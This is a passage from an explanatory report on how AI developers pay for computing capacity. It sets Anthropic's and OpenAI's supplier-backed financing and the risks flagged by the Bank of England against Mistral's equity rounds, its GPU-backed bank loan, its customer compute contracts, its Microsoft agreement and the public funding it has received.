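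Amazon is the clearest example of a supplier that also invests. In April 2026 it agreed to put up to $25 billion into Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion. It would pay $5 billion at once and the rest as Anthropic reached milestones. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon's investment could therefore cover at most about a third of that spending, and the rest would have to come from customers or other investors.

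Anthropic can also borrow from its suppliers, with up to $42 billion in financing available from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, according to Forlini. Broadcom's loans cover rent on chips and carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of requiring cash payments, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

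Anthropic's filing also describes the risks of depending on these suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell competing AI products and need computing power for them, so they could serve themselves first when it is scarce. They can also learn about Anthropic's business from the capacity it orders. Anthropic has spent years on software that moves its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly so that no single supplier can force unfavourable terms on it.

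Anthropic is also starting to take more control of its data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the capacity for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. In some cases it will buy the chips itself, according to Tully. Like Mistral's arrangement in Borlänge, this avoids a cloud provider's margin. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so buying them would greatly increase Anthropic's capital expenditure.

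### How OpenAI pays

OpenAI relies more on investors, because its revenue does not cover its costs. It lost about $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a margin of minus 122%. Its adjusted losses widened again in the third quarter, even as revenue reached $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The article cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability".

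In March 2026 OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Amazon had agreed to provide $50 billion of this, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia, which are both suppliers to OpenAI, therefore accounted for about two thirds of the round. By November OpenAI was seeking more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027.

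OpenAI relies on other companies to build data centres and rent them to it. In 2025 it promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and it reportedly agreed to pay Oracle, a software and cloud company, about $300 billion over five years. Such contracts help suppliers borrow because lenders can see where the repayments should come from. In February 2026 Oracle announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, through debt and new shares, to build capacity for customers including OpenAI. The debt appears in Oracle's accounts, but Oracle's ability to repay it depends partly on OpenAI's payments.

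AMD used its own shares to win OpenAI as a customer. Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI planned to deploy 6 GW of AMD's chips and could buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as deployment and AMD's share price reached set targets. If the deal raises AMD's share price, OpenAI can in effect recover part of the chips' cost from AMD's other shareholders. Nvidia is both a chip supplier to Mistral and a shareholder in it, but Mistral is too small to obtain terms like these.

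OpenAI's plan depends on revenue growth, which has recently stopped. If its run rate stayed at $50 billion while its computing bill averaged $120 billion a year, it would need at least $70 billion a year from investors and lenders before paying its staff. Two flat months do not prove that growth is over, and revenue had nearly tripled in the year to September. But a bad year would be harder for OpenAI to withstand than for Anthropic.

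### The cloud companies' capital expenditure

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta do much of the spending that Anthropic and OpenAI avoid. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast capital expenditure of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $150 billion a year at that pace. The total is about $655 billion a year, enough to pay for the Swedish project every 19 hours. The four companies do not spend all of this on AI, and Meta uses most of its capacity itself. Unlike Mistral, they can pay for much of it from large, established businesses in advertising, software and online retail, but they have also begun to borrow heavily. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more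 than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

### Who loses if demand falls short?

Anthropic's shareholders would take the first loss. If its revenue run rate stayed at $81 billion for a year, the $70.7 billion it owes suppliers would take up 87% of its revenue, leaving about $10 billion for salaries and everything else. Its revenue would have to grow by about 45% to cover even the average computing bill for the following years. Kahn emphasised that Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise to stay.

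Anthropic has more protection than these figures suggest. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, enough to cover many months of losses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. He also said that a developer that orders too little computing power loses customers to competitors. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter suggest that it had ordered too little.

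Suppliers would lose next. Anthropic's minimum payments protect Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if Anthropic can pay them. Sean notes that it pays only as they deliver the capacity, so they must spend on chips and buildings before they receive most of the money. If a developer failed, its suppliers would have to rent out their data centres when demand was weak, and their investments in the developer would lose value at the same time. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion.

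A fall in sales could also cut off some of a developer's financing when it most needs the money. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo, and Amazon has tied $20 billion of its own to milestones.

The last group is the lenders, who may never have dealt with an AI developer. They include the banks and funds that finance data centre builders, and the pension funds and insurers that buy cloud companies' bonds. Before Anthropic's listing, investors already worried that rising interest rates would make debt unaffordable for some data centre builders.

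Against this background, the Financial Policy Committee of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, warned in its *Financial Stability Report* on 26 November 2026 that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Circular financing means that a supplier puts money into a customer, which uses it to buy the supplier's products. Both companies then look stronger, because the supplier reports more sales and the customer can point to a large investor and a secure supply of chips.

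The arrangement may be sound. A supplier that takes shares in a growing customer is in some ways giving it a discount in exchange for part of its future profits, and Anthropic's revenue shows that it has customers outside the circle. The danger is that if businesses bought less AI than expected, a company such as Amazon could lose rent at the same time as its shares in Anthropic and its new data centres lost value.

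*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank put the largest cloud companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure covers existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. It is not a forecast of losses, since most of these companies are profitable and the data centres would keep some value. The Bank also judged that the UK's financial system had so far been resilient.

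A slump that began in the United States would hurt Mistral too. Lenders who had lost money on American data centres would probably charge more to finance French and Swedish ones. GPUs would become cheaper to buy or rent, which would help Mistral expand, but the chips it had already bought with borrowed money would be worth less as security for its loans.

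## Which investors and lenders finance Mistral?

Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion in five funding rounds and borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy Nvidia chips. The Dutch company ASML and South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the two largest rounds. More than four fifths of the combined total has arrived since September 2025.

### Selling shares and borrowing against chips

A company that sells new shares (equity) never has to repay the buyers, who become part owners. They gain if the company grows and lose money if it fails. In exchange, the existing owners' share of the company shrinks, which is called dilution. If a company worth €18 billion sells €3 billion of new shares, it is worth €21 billion with the new cash, and the new shareholders own 3/21 of it, or about 14%. Someone who owned 10% before the sale owns about 8.6% afterwards.

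A lender gets interest and repayment on fixed dates but no share of the company, so the owners keep all the gains from its growth. If GPUs secure the loan, the lender can seize and sell them when the borrower stops paying. With that protection, lenders accept a lower return than shareholders would want. But the borrower must make its payments even if the chips earn nothing.

Young companies usually start with equity because they have little to offer a lender. A bank that lends to a start-up without revenue risks the whole loan to earn only interest, while a shareholder's possible gain is unlimited. Mistral was two months old at its first funding round. By the time it borrowed the $830 million, it had a revenue run rate of more than $400 million and over 100 large customers, and it needed hardware that a bank could resell.

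Chips are risky collateral because they lose value quickly. Suppose lenders lent the full $830 million for GPUs that lose their value evenly over five years, and the borrower repaid the principal evenly over six. After two years the chips would be worth about $498 million on paper and the remaining debt would be $553 million, so a sale at that value would leave the lenders $55 million short. Lenders can protect themselves by demanding faster repayment, financing only part of the price, or requiring a customer contract that will cover the payments.

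### From ASML's round to Samsung's

Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, €385 million that December and €600 million in June 2024, according to Orrick (2025), the law firm that has advised it since its founding. In September 2025 it raised another €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML invested €1.3 billion of that for about 11% of the company and became its main shareholder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025).

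On 8 September 2026 Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round. The co-leads were the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission helped to found, and the investment firm PSG Equity, already a shareholder. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral calls this the largest equity round a European technology company has ever completed. The new shareholders included the investment firm Advent, funds managed by BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. ASML, Nvidia and several American venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, invested again.

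Mistral sold a stake of about 14% in this round, almost the same percentage as in the round a year earlier. A shareholder who bought nothing in either round would have seen their stake shrink to about 73% of its original size.

Mistral's valuation rose about 80% in twelve months; Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation in Europe’s largest tech* that it had "nearly doubled". The new valuation includes the €3 billion in cash that investors had just paid in. Without that cash, investors valued Mistral at about €18 billion, 54% more than after the previous round. At the new price, the shares that ASML bought for €1.3 billion would be worth about €2 billion.

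Mistral plans to spend the €3 billion on research, computing power for training, other infrastructure and commercial expansion, but has not published a breakdown. The money therefore can't all be counted towards the €4 billion data centre programme.

### What the investors gain besides shares

ASML, which makes the lithography machines that chipmakers use to print circuits, wants to use Mistral's models in its products, research and operations (ASML, 2025). Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, also took a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee. The role is advisory, so ASML can influence Mistral's technology decisions but not control them. ASML has since agreed to buy computing capacity from Mistral in advance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*.

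Samsung will use Mistral's models in its chip business, for example to detect defects and adjust factory equipment. The models will run on Samsung's own premises to keep sensitive production data there, according to Samsung (2026). Samsung did not disclose the size of its investment, according to MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026). In July the Financial Times had reported talks about an investment of up to €1 billion, which at the final valuation would buy a little under 5% of Mistral.

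Samsung is also one of the world's largest makers of memory chips, which have been in short supply. Leprince-Ringuet (2026) argued in *Samsung in talks to back Mistral’s Series D, say reports* that its investment would therefore give Mistral "a significant strategic asset". *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Mensch had visited a Samsung chip campus in April to discuss supplies. But Samsung did not promise in its September announcement to supply Mistral with memory. In addition, the chips that Mistral is known to have bought are from Nvidia and come with their fastest memory already built in. An investor that makes memory would help more if Mistral began to design its own servers or buy chips from other companies.

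The Scaleup Europe Fund, worth about €5 billion, aims to help European technology companies grow without having to raise money abroad. The European Commission has committed €1 billion to it, on the same terms as the private investors, according to the European Innovation Council. The Swedish investment firm EQT manages the fund, and Mistral was its third investment, as Lepke, Braun and colleagues wrote for EQT. The fund's first investment in a company is normally €30 million to €300 million, according to EQT's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. If it kept to that range, it supplied at most a tenth of Mistral's €3 billion round, and the Commission's indirect contribution was around €60 million or less. The French public investment bank Bpifrance and Luxembourg also contributed public money, but private investors probably supplied most of the round.

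Several of Mistral's backers have more than one kind of business with it.

| Company | Shareholder | Lender | Customer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | yes | | yes | |
| Samsung | yes | | yes | possibly, of memory |
| Nvidia | yes | | apparently | yes |
| BNP Paribas | yes | yes | yes | |
| Bpifrance | yes | yes | | |
| HSBC | | yes | yes | |

Nvidia has the most complicated relationship with Mistral. It sold Mistral the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel and owns shares in the company. Some of the capacity there will also be available to Nvidia, according to Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral on the loan. This is a small example of the circular financing that worries the Bank of England. BNP Paribas and Bpifrance face a simpler risk, since a collapse in demand could cost them money on both their shares and their loans at once.

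Stanciuc contrasts this industrial backing with "the American venture stack". The contrast is fair for the lead investors, but American venture capital firms took part in the last two rounds.

### The $830 million loan

Mistral announced the loan on 30 March 2026. Five of the seven banks are French: Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, La Banque Postale and Natixis. The other two are Britain's HSBC and Japan's MUFG. The loan helps pay for buying, installing and running 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

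The banks lent about $720 million plus €94 million, according to Gide. Mistral probably wanted mostly dollars because Nvidia is an American supplier. But about 60% of Mistral's revenue came from Europe in early 2026, so a stronger dollar would make the loan harder to repay. Gide also advised Mistral on hedging, which suggests Mistral arranged some protection against changes in exchange or interest rates.

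Linklaters, which advised the banks, describes the loan as the first "limited recourse" financing of GPUs in Europe. In such a loan, the lender relies mainly on one project's equipment and income and has only restricted claims on the rest of the company, whereas an ordinary company loan lets the lender pursue everything the borrower owns. If the French chips earned too little, the banks could probably take the chips but not all of Mistral's cash or its models, so they had to judge whether the chips would earn enough to repay the loan. The exact collateral is undisclosed, but it would usually be the GPUs and the income from them.

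The interest rate and length of the loan are also undisclosed. Laurent (2026) pointed out in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* that Mistral did not give the conditions. Neither law firm has published them.

An American loan is a rough comparison for the length of Mistral's. In December 2026 CoreWeave, one of Mistral's cloud suppliers, set terms to borrow $4.3 billion over six years to buy Nvidia equipment, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*. CoreWeave will use the equipment to serve a contract with Meta, so its lenders can count on payments from a very profitable customer. Mistral will use part of its French capacity to train its own models, which brings in no money directly. Lenders would normally want a higher rate or a shorter term to finance capacity used this way, although Nvidia's interest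 in it may have reassured them.

Borrowing has so far worked out well for Mistral's owners. The loan was worth €722 million when Mistral announced it. Raising that much by selling shares at the September 2025 valuation would have meant giving up about 5.8% of the company, a stake worth about €1.05 billion six months after the loan. If Mistral repays the loan evenly over six years, the interest rate would have to be well over 10% for borrowing to cost the owners as much as giving up that stake. They could not have known this in March, and the comparison would look very different if Mistral's valuation had fallen.

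### Fluidstack's departure and the opening date

Mistral first planned to have Fluidstack provide the chips for its cluster at Bruyères-le-Châtel. In March 2025 Fluidstack announced that it would deliver the cluster that year. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack had left the project, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). Fluidstack had also dropped plans for a €10 billion data centre at Bosquel in northern France. It was turning to the United States after winning larger contracts, presumably including Anthropic's $50 billion plan for Texas and New York. If so, Mistral lost a supplier partly because a richer competitor needed Fluidstack.

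Mistral bought chips for a site where Fluidstack was supposed to provide them. It probably took over this work gradually, well before Fluidstack's departure became public. Mistral announced its loan twelve days after Bloomberg's report, and seven banks are unlikely to have negotiated a new type of loan that quickly. Mistral had also begun buying equipment in April 2025 and received its first racks that July. Neither company appears to have given a date for the change.

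Eclairion still owns the site, which can supply up to 60 MW. The investment firm Tikehau Capital had put €160 million into Eclairion by early 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics. Mistral's loan for the chips was more than four times that amount.

Fluidstack had promised the full cluster for 2025, but by March 2026 Mistral expected the new GPUs to come online in the second quarter of that year. A July news report described the site as operational, which fits the later date. Mistral has not confirmed when all 13,800 GPUs were running, so the full cluster may have come online after that quarter.

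The new chips bring Mistral's capacity to 44 MW, slightly more than the 40 MW in the original plan. At the plan's allowance of about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, the 13,800 GB300s would use about 30 MW. Older equipment, such as the GB200s that Mistral received in 2025, presumably accounts for most of the rest.

### Further borrowing and a stock market listing

By early December 2026, Mistral appears not to have announced a second loan, bond or chip lease, or explained how it will pay for the chips in Borlänge. The Nvidia equipment for that site would cost about $805 million at Huang's prices, so another loan the size of the French one would cover all of it. Mistral could also pay with a little under a quarter of the €3 billion it raised in September. Linklaters expects limited recourse loans to become a standard way of financing GPUs in Europe, though law firms earn fees from such loans. A second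 loan should at least be easier to arrange than the first.

A stock market listing looks further off. In March 2025 Mensch called it the natural path "at some point" for a company that wants to stay independent, but said Mistral was not working towards one, according to Sifted. In September 2026 the chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that the timing was "still up in the air" and that no discussions were under way. A listing would give Mistral access to many more investors and require it to publish detailed accounts, including the terms of its larger debts.

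### Is money still scarce for a European developer?

Mistral's recent valuations suggest that investors do not discount it for being European. Its valuation in September was above the €20 billion reported in July. Investors also paid at least as much for each dollar of its revenue as they paid for Anthropic's. Mistral's $24 billion valuation is 24 times the $1 billion run rate it hopes to reach by the end of 2026, whereas Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was about 20 times its run rate at the time.

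Other European developers cannot assume that investors and lenders will treat them the same way. Mistral is the obvious candidate for any investor or government that wants a European alternative to the American companies, and few others could offer ASML or Samsung as much. EQT argues that Europe lacks growth capital. It has a commercial interest in saying so, since it manages a fund meant to solve the problem, but the Commission would have had little reason to commit €1 billion if the money were easy to find.

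Mistral's record round raised about $3.5 billion, far less than its American rivals Anthropic and OpenAI, which raised $65 billion in May and $122 billion in March, respectively. Mistral and OpenAI each sold a stake of about 14%, while Anthropic sold less than 7%.

Mistral's size therefore limits its fundraising more than any reluctance among investors does. To raise $65 billion at its September share price, it would have had to sell about three quarters of the company. It can borrow on top of the equity it raises, but only as much as banks believe the chips' earnings can repay.

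## Can customers and governments pay for the rest?

Customers' contracts could help Mistral borrow much of what it needs to reach 200 MW of capacity by the end of 2027. They are much less likely to get it to 1 GW by 2030, because the equipment alone would cost three to four times all the money Mistral has raised. Governments have bought shares, lent money and signed contracts, but the sums they have disclosed are tiny compared with the cost of a data centre.

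### The sum still to find

At $38 million per megawatt, towards the low end of published estimates, 200 MW would cost about $7.6 billion and 1 GW about $38 billion. Mistral's shareholders and banks have provided about $7.7 billion in total since 2023. The 200 MW target would therefore take nearly all of that money, much of which has already gone on salaries, research and rented GPUs.

Renting space in other companies' buildings reduces Mistral's bill. But by Huang's and Tully's estimates, chips and other equipment make up roughly 60% to 80% of a data centre's cost, so Mistral must still raise about that share itself.

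| | 200 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cost at $38 million per megawatt | $7.6 billion | $38 billion |
| Whole cost at $60 million per megawatt | $12 billion | $60 billion |
| Equipment only, at the lower cost | $4.6 billion to $6.1 billion | $23 billion to $30 billion |

Mistral already has some of this equipment. The French loan brought its capacity to 44 MW, and Fortune (2026) reported that 50 MW was due by the summer. If Mistral starts from 44 MW, equipment for the other 156 MW would cost $3.6 billion to $4.7 billion at the lower price. The September funding round raised about $3.5 billion. If half of that went on equipment, Mistral would need to borrow another $1.8 billion to $3 billion, or two to four loans the size of the French one. That would be ambitious for a single year, but possible.

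The second target is much harder. Going from 44 MW to 1 GW would require $22 billion to $29 billion of equipment, or six to eight times the September round. By 2030 the chips Mistral installed in 2025 will also be about five years old and due for replacement. At the rent assumed earlier for Borlänge, €1.5 million per megawatt per year, a gigawatt would cost €1.5 billion a year, more than the revenue run rate Mistral hopes to reach by the end of 2026.

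### How European Compute Units work

On 11 August 2026 Mistral announced the European Compute Unit (ECU), a contract through which customers can help close this gap. The customer commits money for several years in return for access to capacity that Mistral will build.

The customer first signs up for around five years with no early exit, terms that Stanciuc attributes to Lacroix. Mistral adds these commitments together and can show them to lenders as evidence that the new capacity will earn money. It then leases space, buys chips and installs them. Once the machines are running, the customer can use them through any of Mistral Compute's products and switch between these as its needs change. Mistral AI argues that a group of companies can support infrastructure "at a scale no participant could secure alone", and says their combined demand will help determine what it builds and where.

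The first five customers are ASML, the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus, the French consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM, and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Mistral's announcement doesn't give the size of any commitment or how much computing one unit buys. A unit could represent a fixed amount of computing or a fixed sum to spend at Mistral's future prices. Each new generation of chips tends to make computing cheaper, so a customer that locked in a 2026 price for a fixed amount of computing could be overpaying by 2030.

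The announcement also does not specify when customers will pay. If they pay in advance, they are in effect lending Mistral money to buy chips. If they pay only as they use the machines, Mistral has to raise the money elsewhere and can use the contracts only to reassure whoever provides it. Stanciuc calls the arrangement a "forward sale" and points out that customers bear the risk of late delivery, since the infrastructure is "mostly still drawings".

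A customer might still sensibly accept these terms. GPUs are scarce, and Anthropic's experience in the third quarter showed how much more a buyer can pay for capacity at short notice. European customers also have a political reason to sign. In June 2026 the US government paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models, which made technological independence more urgent in Europe, Dastin reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. A European company that had built its software on those models had reason to want an alternative.

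### What a bank would lend against a contract

To see what a contract like this is worth to a lender, suppose a customer commits €100 million over five years, or €20 million a year, and Mistral spends €8 million of that each year on electricity, rent, staff and repairs. That leaves €12 million a year to repay a loan.

A careful lender won't let Mistral commit the whole €12 million to debt payments, because costs could rise or a machine could fail. It might want the available cash to be at least 1.3 times the annual debt service (interest and repayments). That limits debt service to €12 million divided by 1.3, or about €9.2 million a year. At 8% interest, five yearly payments of that size would repay a loan of about €37 million.

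| Step in the example | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer's payment each year | €20 million |
| Running costs each year | €8 million |
| Cash available each year | €12 million |
| Highest debt service at 1.3 times cover | €9.2 million |
| Loan this repays over five years at 8% | €37 million |

So a contract worth €100 million supports a loan of about €37 million. If the equipment to serve the customer costs €45 million, Mistral must get the other €8 million from its shareholders or its own earnings. The lender will probably want Mistral to spend that money first, so that Mistral takes the first loss if the project fails.

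Less favourable terms would shrink the loan. If the customer started paying a year after the bank lent the money, the extra interest would reduce the loan to about €34 million. With cover of 1.5 times instead of 1.3, it would be about €32 million, and with interest at 12% instead of 8%, about €33 million. A lender that doubted the customer's ability to pay could easily ask for both higher cover and a higher rate.

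In this example, each euro of borrowing needs about €2.70 of signed contracts. The remaining equipment for the 1 GW target would cost at least $22 billion. If Mistral borrowed 80% of that minimum, it would need about $47 billion of five-year contracts, or more than $9 billion a year. It would also have to raise more than $4 billion of equity, on top of what it spends on research.

Even that assumes customers pay for all the new capacity, but Mistral also wants some of it to train its own models. If Mistral kept half the capacity for itself and paid for it with equity, it would need at least $11 billion for that half. It could reduce that sum by renting out its chips by day and training on them at night, but customers with guaranteed capacity may want it at night too.

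Contracts therefore help most with the part of Mistral's business that resembles an ordinary cloud company. Mistral's research still depends on money from shareholders, or on profits the company has yet to make.

### Microsoft's agreement

Mistral's largest known customer for capacity is an American company, Microsoft. On 21 July 2026 the two companies announced a "multibillion-dollar agreement" to expand AI infrastructure in Europe (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026). Mistral will add thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and Microsoft has committed to use part of the capacity.

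Microsoft gets more computing power in Europe without building all of it. Its Azure cloud customers will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres, according to Dastin. Microsoft also gets Mistral's Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 models for Foundry, its platform where businesses build AI applications, and Medium 3.5 for Copilot Studio, its tool for making AI assistants. The agreement may also help Microsoft politically. Colliander (2026), in *Microsoft i miljardavtal med europeisk AI-utmanare*, notes that the European Commission was considering whether to classify Azure as a "gatekeeper", which would subject it to stricter competition rules.

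Mistral gets a large customer and a bigger sales force. Mensch told the Wall Street Journal that "distribution is king". Mistral and Microsoft will pursue business customers together, and Microsoft will support trials and offer Azure credits. Two thirds of Mistral's customers already work with Microsoft, according to Colliander.

Microsoft appears to be paying Mistral for capacity, perhaps partly in advance, although news reports described it as funding Mistral's expansion. Microsoft was already a small shareholder, but its president, Brad Smith, said the agreement included no new stake. Mensch declined to give Dastin any specifics, and the companies have not published the exact sum, the length of the contract, the number of megawatts or the minimum that Microsoft must pay. Nor have they said whether Microsoft can leave early, as Anthropic and SpaceX both could under their first contract.

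Even $2 billion, the smallest sum that fits the description, would help a lot. On the terms in the example, a firm contract for that amount would support a loan of about $740 million. Lenders see very little risk that Microsoft will fail to pay, so they might accept cover of only 1.1 times, which could raise the loan to about $870 million. A loan of that size would roughly match the French loan and equip 20 to 40 MW, depending on the price of the chips. If the agreement is worth $5 billion, the loan could be about $2 billion, much of what Mistral needs to borrow for its 2027 target.

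But Microsoft will use the capacity it pays for, so those chips won't train Mistral's models or serve its ECU customers. The agreement could bring Mistral close to 200 MW while adding much less capacity for its own research. It is also hard to reconcile with Mensch's claim of independence from American companies. Smith's description of it as a combination of American and European technology is more accurate, because a European company that uses Mistral's machines through Azure still depends on an American supplier for the software around them.

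On 24 August, Mistral announced a smaller collaboration with HUMAIN, a state-backed Saudi AI company. The two plan to develop Arabic-language models and sell AI to regulated industries in the region. Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) puts the collaboration's value "in the hundreds of millions of Euros" but does not make clear who pays whom. It also says that results may depend on "subsequent commercial agreements". Mistral "will explore" using HUMAIN's data centres but does not commit to renting them. Any capacity there would not count towards the 1 GW because it would be outside the EU, though the collaboration could still bring in revenue that Mistral spends in Europe.

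### Public money

Public bodies have already put money into Mistral, nearly all of it as investments or loans on which they expect a return. France is the most involved. Bpifrance was already a shareholder before the September 2025 round, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, both publicly owned banks, also contributed to the French loan. Caisse des Dépôts owns Bpifrance jointly with the French state and controls the postal group that owns La Banque Postale. The ECU customer is therefore also connected to one of Mistral's shareholders and two of its lenders.

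Luxembourg invested €10 million in the September 2026 round, according to Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026). That is a third of one percent of the €3 billion, and would pay for about a third of a megawatt. Luxembourg is probably more valuable as a customer. The Luxembourg Government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) describes a June 2025 agreement to use AI within the state and work with public research institutes. In return, Mistral would open offices there. Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) describes a separate contract with the Ministry of Defence for the country's armed forces. France's armed forces are also a customer, but neither country appears to have published what it pays.

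Belgium has an indirect stake in Mistral. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists Belfius, a bank the Belgian state nationalised in 2011, among the existing investors that joined the round. The European Commission also has a small indirect stake through the Scaleup Europe Fund.

For Mistral, the larger European schemes are still only plans. The best known would use public and private money to build AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres. In 2025 the European Commission set out to mobilise €20 billion for a handful of them, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. At the 2.2 kilowatts per GPU planned for Bruyères-le-Châtel, one gigafactory would need about 220 MW, slightly more than Mistral's total target for 2027. Joining a winning consortium could therefore change Mistral's position considerably, although it would have to share the machines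 with its partners. By early December 2026, no gigafactory award to Mistral appears to have been announced.

Seven countries, including Luxembourg, also want to pool their supercomputers and more than €800 million of private money in a European AI research laboratory called Efai. It should start work in 2027, but the countries have not yet agreed what each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*. The laboratory is meant to finance research, so it would not directly pay for Mistral's data centres, and it might compete with Mistral for researchers.

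Mistral has also asked for cheaper electricity. Chang (2026), in *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*, reports the company's argument that American companies could buy cheap French power and resell it as AI services at far higher prices. A saving of €10 per megawatt-hour would be worth up to €18 million a year to Mistral at 200 MW and €88 million at 1 GW, but it would take centuries to equal the cost of the chips. Six days after Chang's report, Mistral agreed to let Microsoft's customers use its French data centres, so a rule reserving cheap power for European companies would have to specify whether that use qualified.

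Public purchasing could contribute more if government bodies favoured European suppliers when buying AI, which would give Mistral contracts it could borrow against. No general EU preference of this kind appears to be in force. One obstacle is the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, under which the EU has opened many public contracts to American bidders. Governments have more freedom when they buy for defence, where Mistral already has customers. *European AI*, Mistral's published list of policies it wants, includes a fast-track visa for AI researchers and engineers, which might help the company hire but would not help it pay for chips.

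| Public support | Form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bpifrance | shares and part of the French loan | provided |
| La Banque Postale | part of the French loan | provided |
| Luxembourg | €10 million of shares | invested |
| European Commission | indirect stake, probably €60 million or less | invested through a fund |
| French and Luxembourg governments | payments for AI services | contracts signed, amounts undisclosed |
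| Caisse des Dépôts | ECU commitment | signed, amount undisclosed |
| AI gigafactories | shared funding for data centres | no known award to Mistral |
| Efai | research funding and supercomputers | planned for 2027 |
| Cheaper French electricity | lower running costs | requested by Mistral |
| EU procurement preference | more government orders | apparently not in force |

The two disclosed or estimated equity contributions, from Luxembourg and the Commission, total about €70 million at most, little more than 2% of the September round. Bpifrance's stake and its part of the loan would raise the total, perhaps by a lot, but Bpifrance has published neither figure. Without a gigafactory award, public bodies will probably matter more to Mistral as customers than as sources of capital.

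### Do these orders show wider demand?

Mistral presents the ECU commitments as evidence that European companies want its capacity. Stanciuc objects that ASML is both an investor and a customer, and that an investor's order is weaker evidence of demand in the open market. A shareholder may sign partly to protect its investment, and a state body may sign because its government wants a French company to succeed, but an ordinary insurer or retailer would have neither reason to sign.

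The objection applies to more than ASML. CMA CGM was among the investors named in press reports of Mistral's December 2023 round, and Caisse des Dépôts is state-owned. Capgemini sells AI projects to other companies, so it may be counting on clients who haven't signed yet. Amadeus is therefore the clearest sign of outside demand among the five. Microsoft is also a shareholder, but its stake is so small that it can hardly explain a contract worth billions.

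There is good evidence that some of these customers use Mistral's technology. ASML's lithography machines run around the clock, and its engineers need to find faults quickly. At a Mistral event, an ASML representative said that a tool built with Mistral's models was "120 times faster with a similar accuracy", according to VentureBeat. ASML also uses AI agents to check its software for defects. CMA CGM's chief executive, Rodolphe Saadé, says thousands of its employees are getting Mistral's tools, including some in customer care. Mistral naturally picks satisfied customers to speak at its events and in its announcements, but the uses they describe are specific and plausible.

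ASML's stake in Mistral is also too small to justify paying for capacity it doesn't need. ASML owns roughly a tenth of the company, so for every €100 it wasted this way, its shares would gain at most about €10 in value. It would need a strong strategic reason to accept that loss for five years.

Customers can use Mistral's models without using its computers, and most do. ASML's diagnostic tool is therefore evidence of demand for the models, but only weak evidence of demand for a gigawatt of capacity.

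A bank cares less about why a customer signed than about whether it can pay, so orders from ASML and Microsoft can support a loan whatever their motives. The motives matter when Mistral looks for its next fifty customers, because most of them will have no Mistral shares to protect. The first outside customers joined Mistral Compute only in March 2026, so it will be some time before renewals show whether such customers want to stay.

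## Can Mistral's revenue carry the cost?

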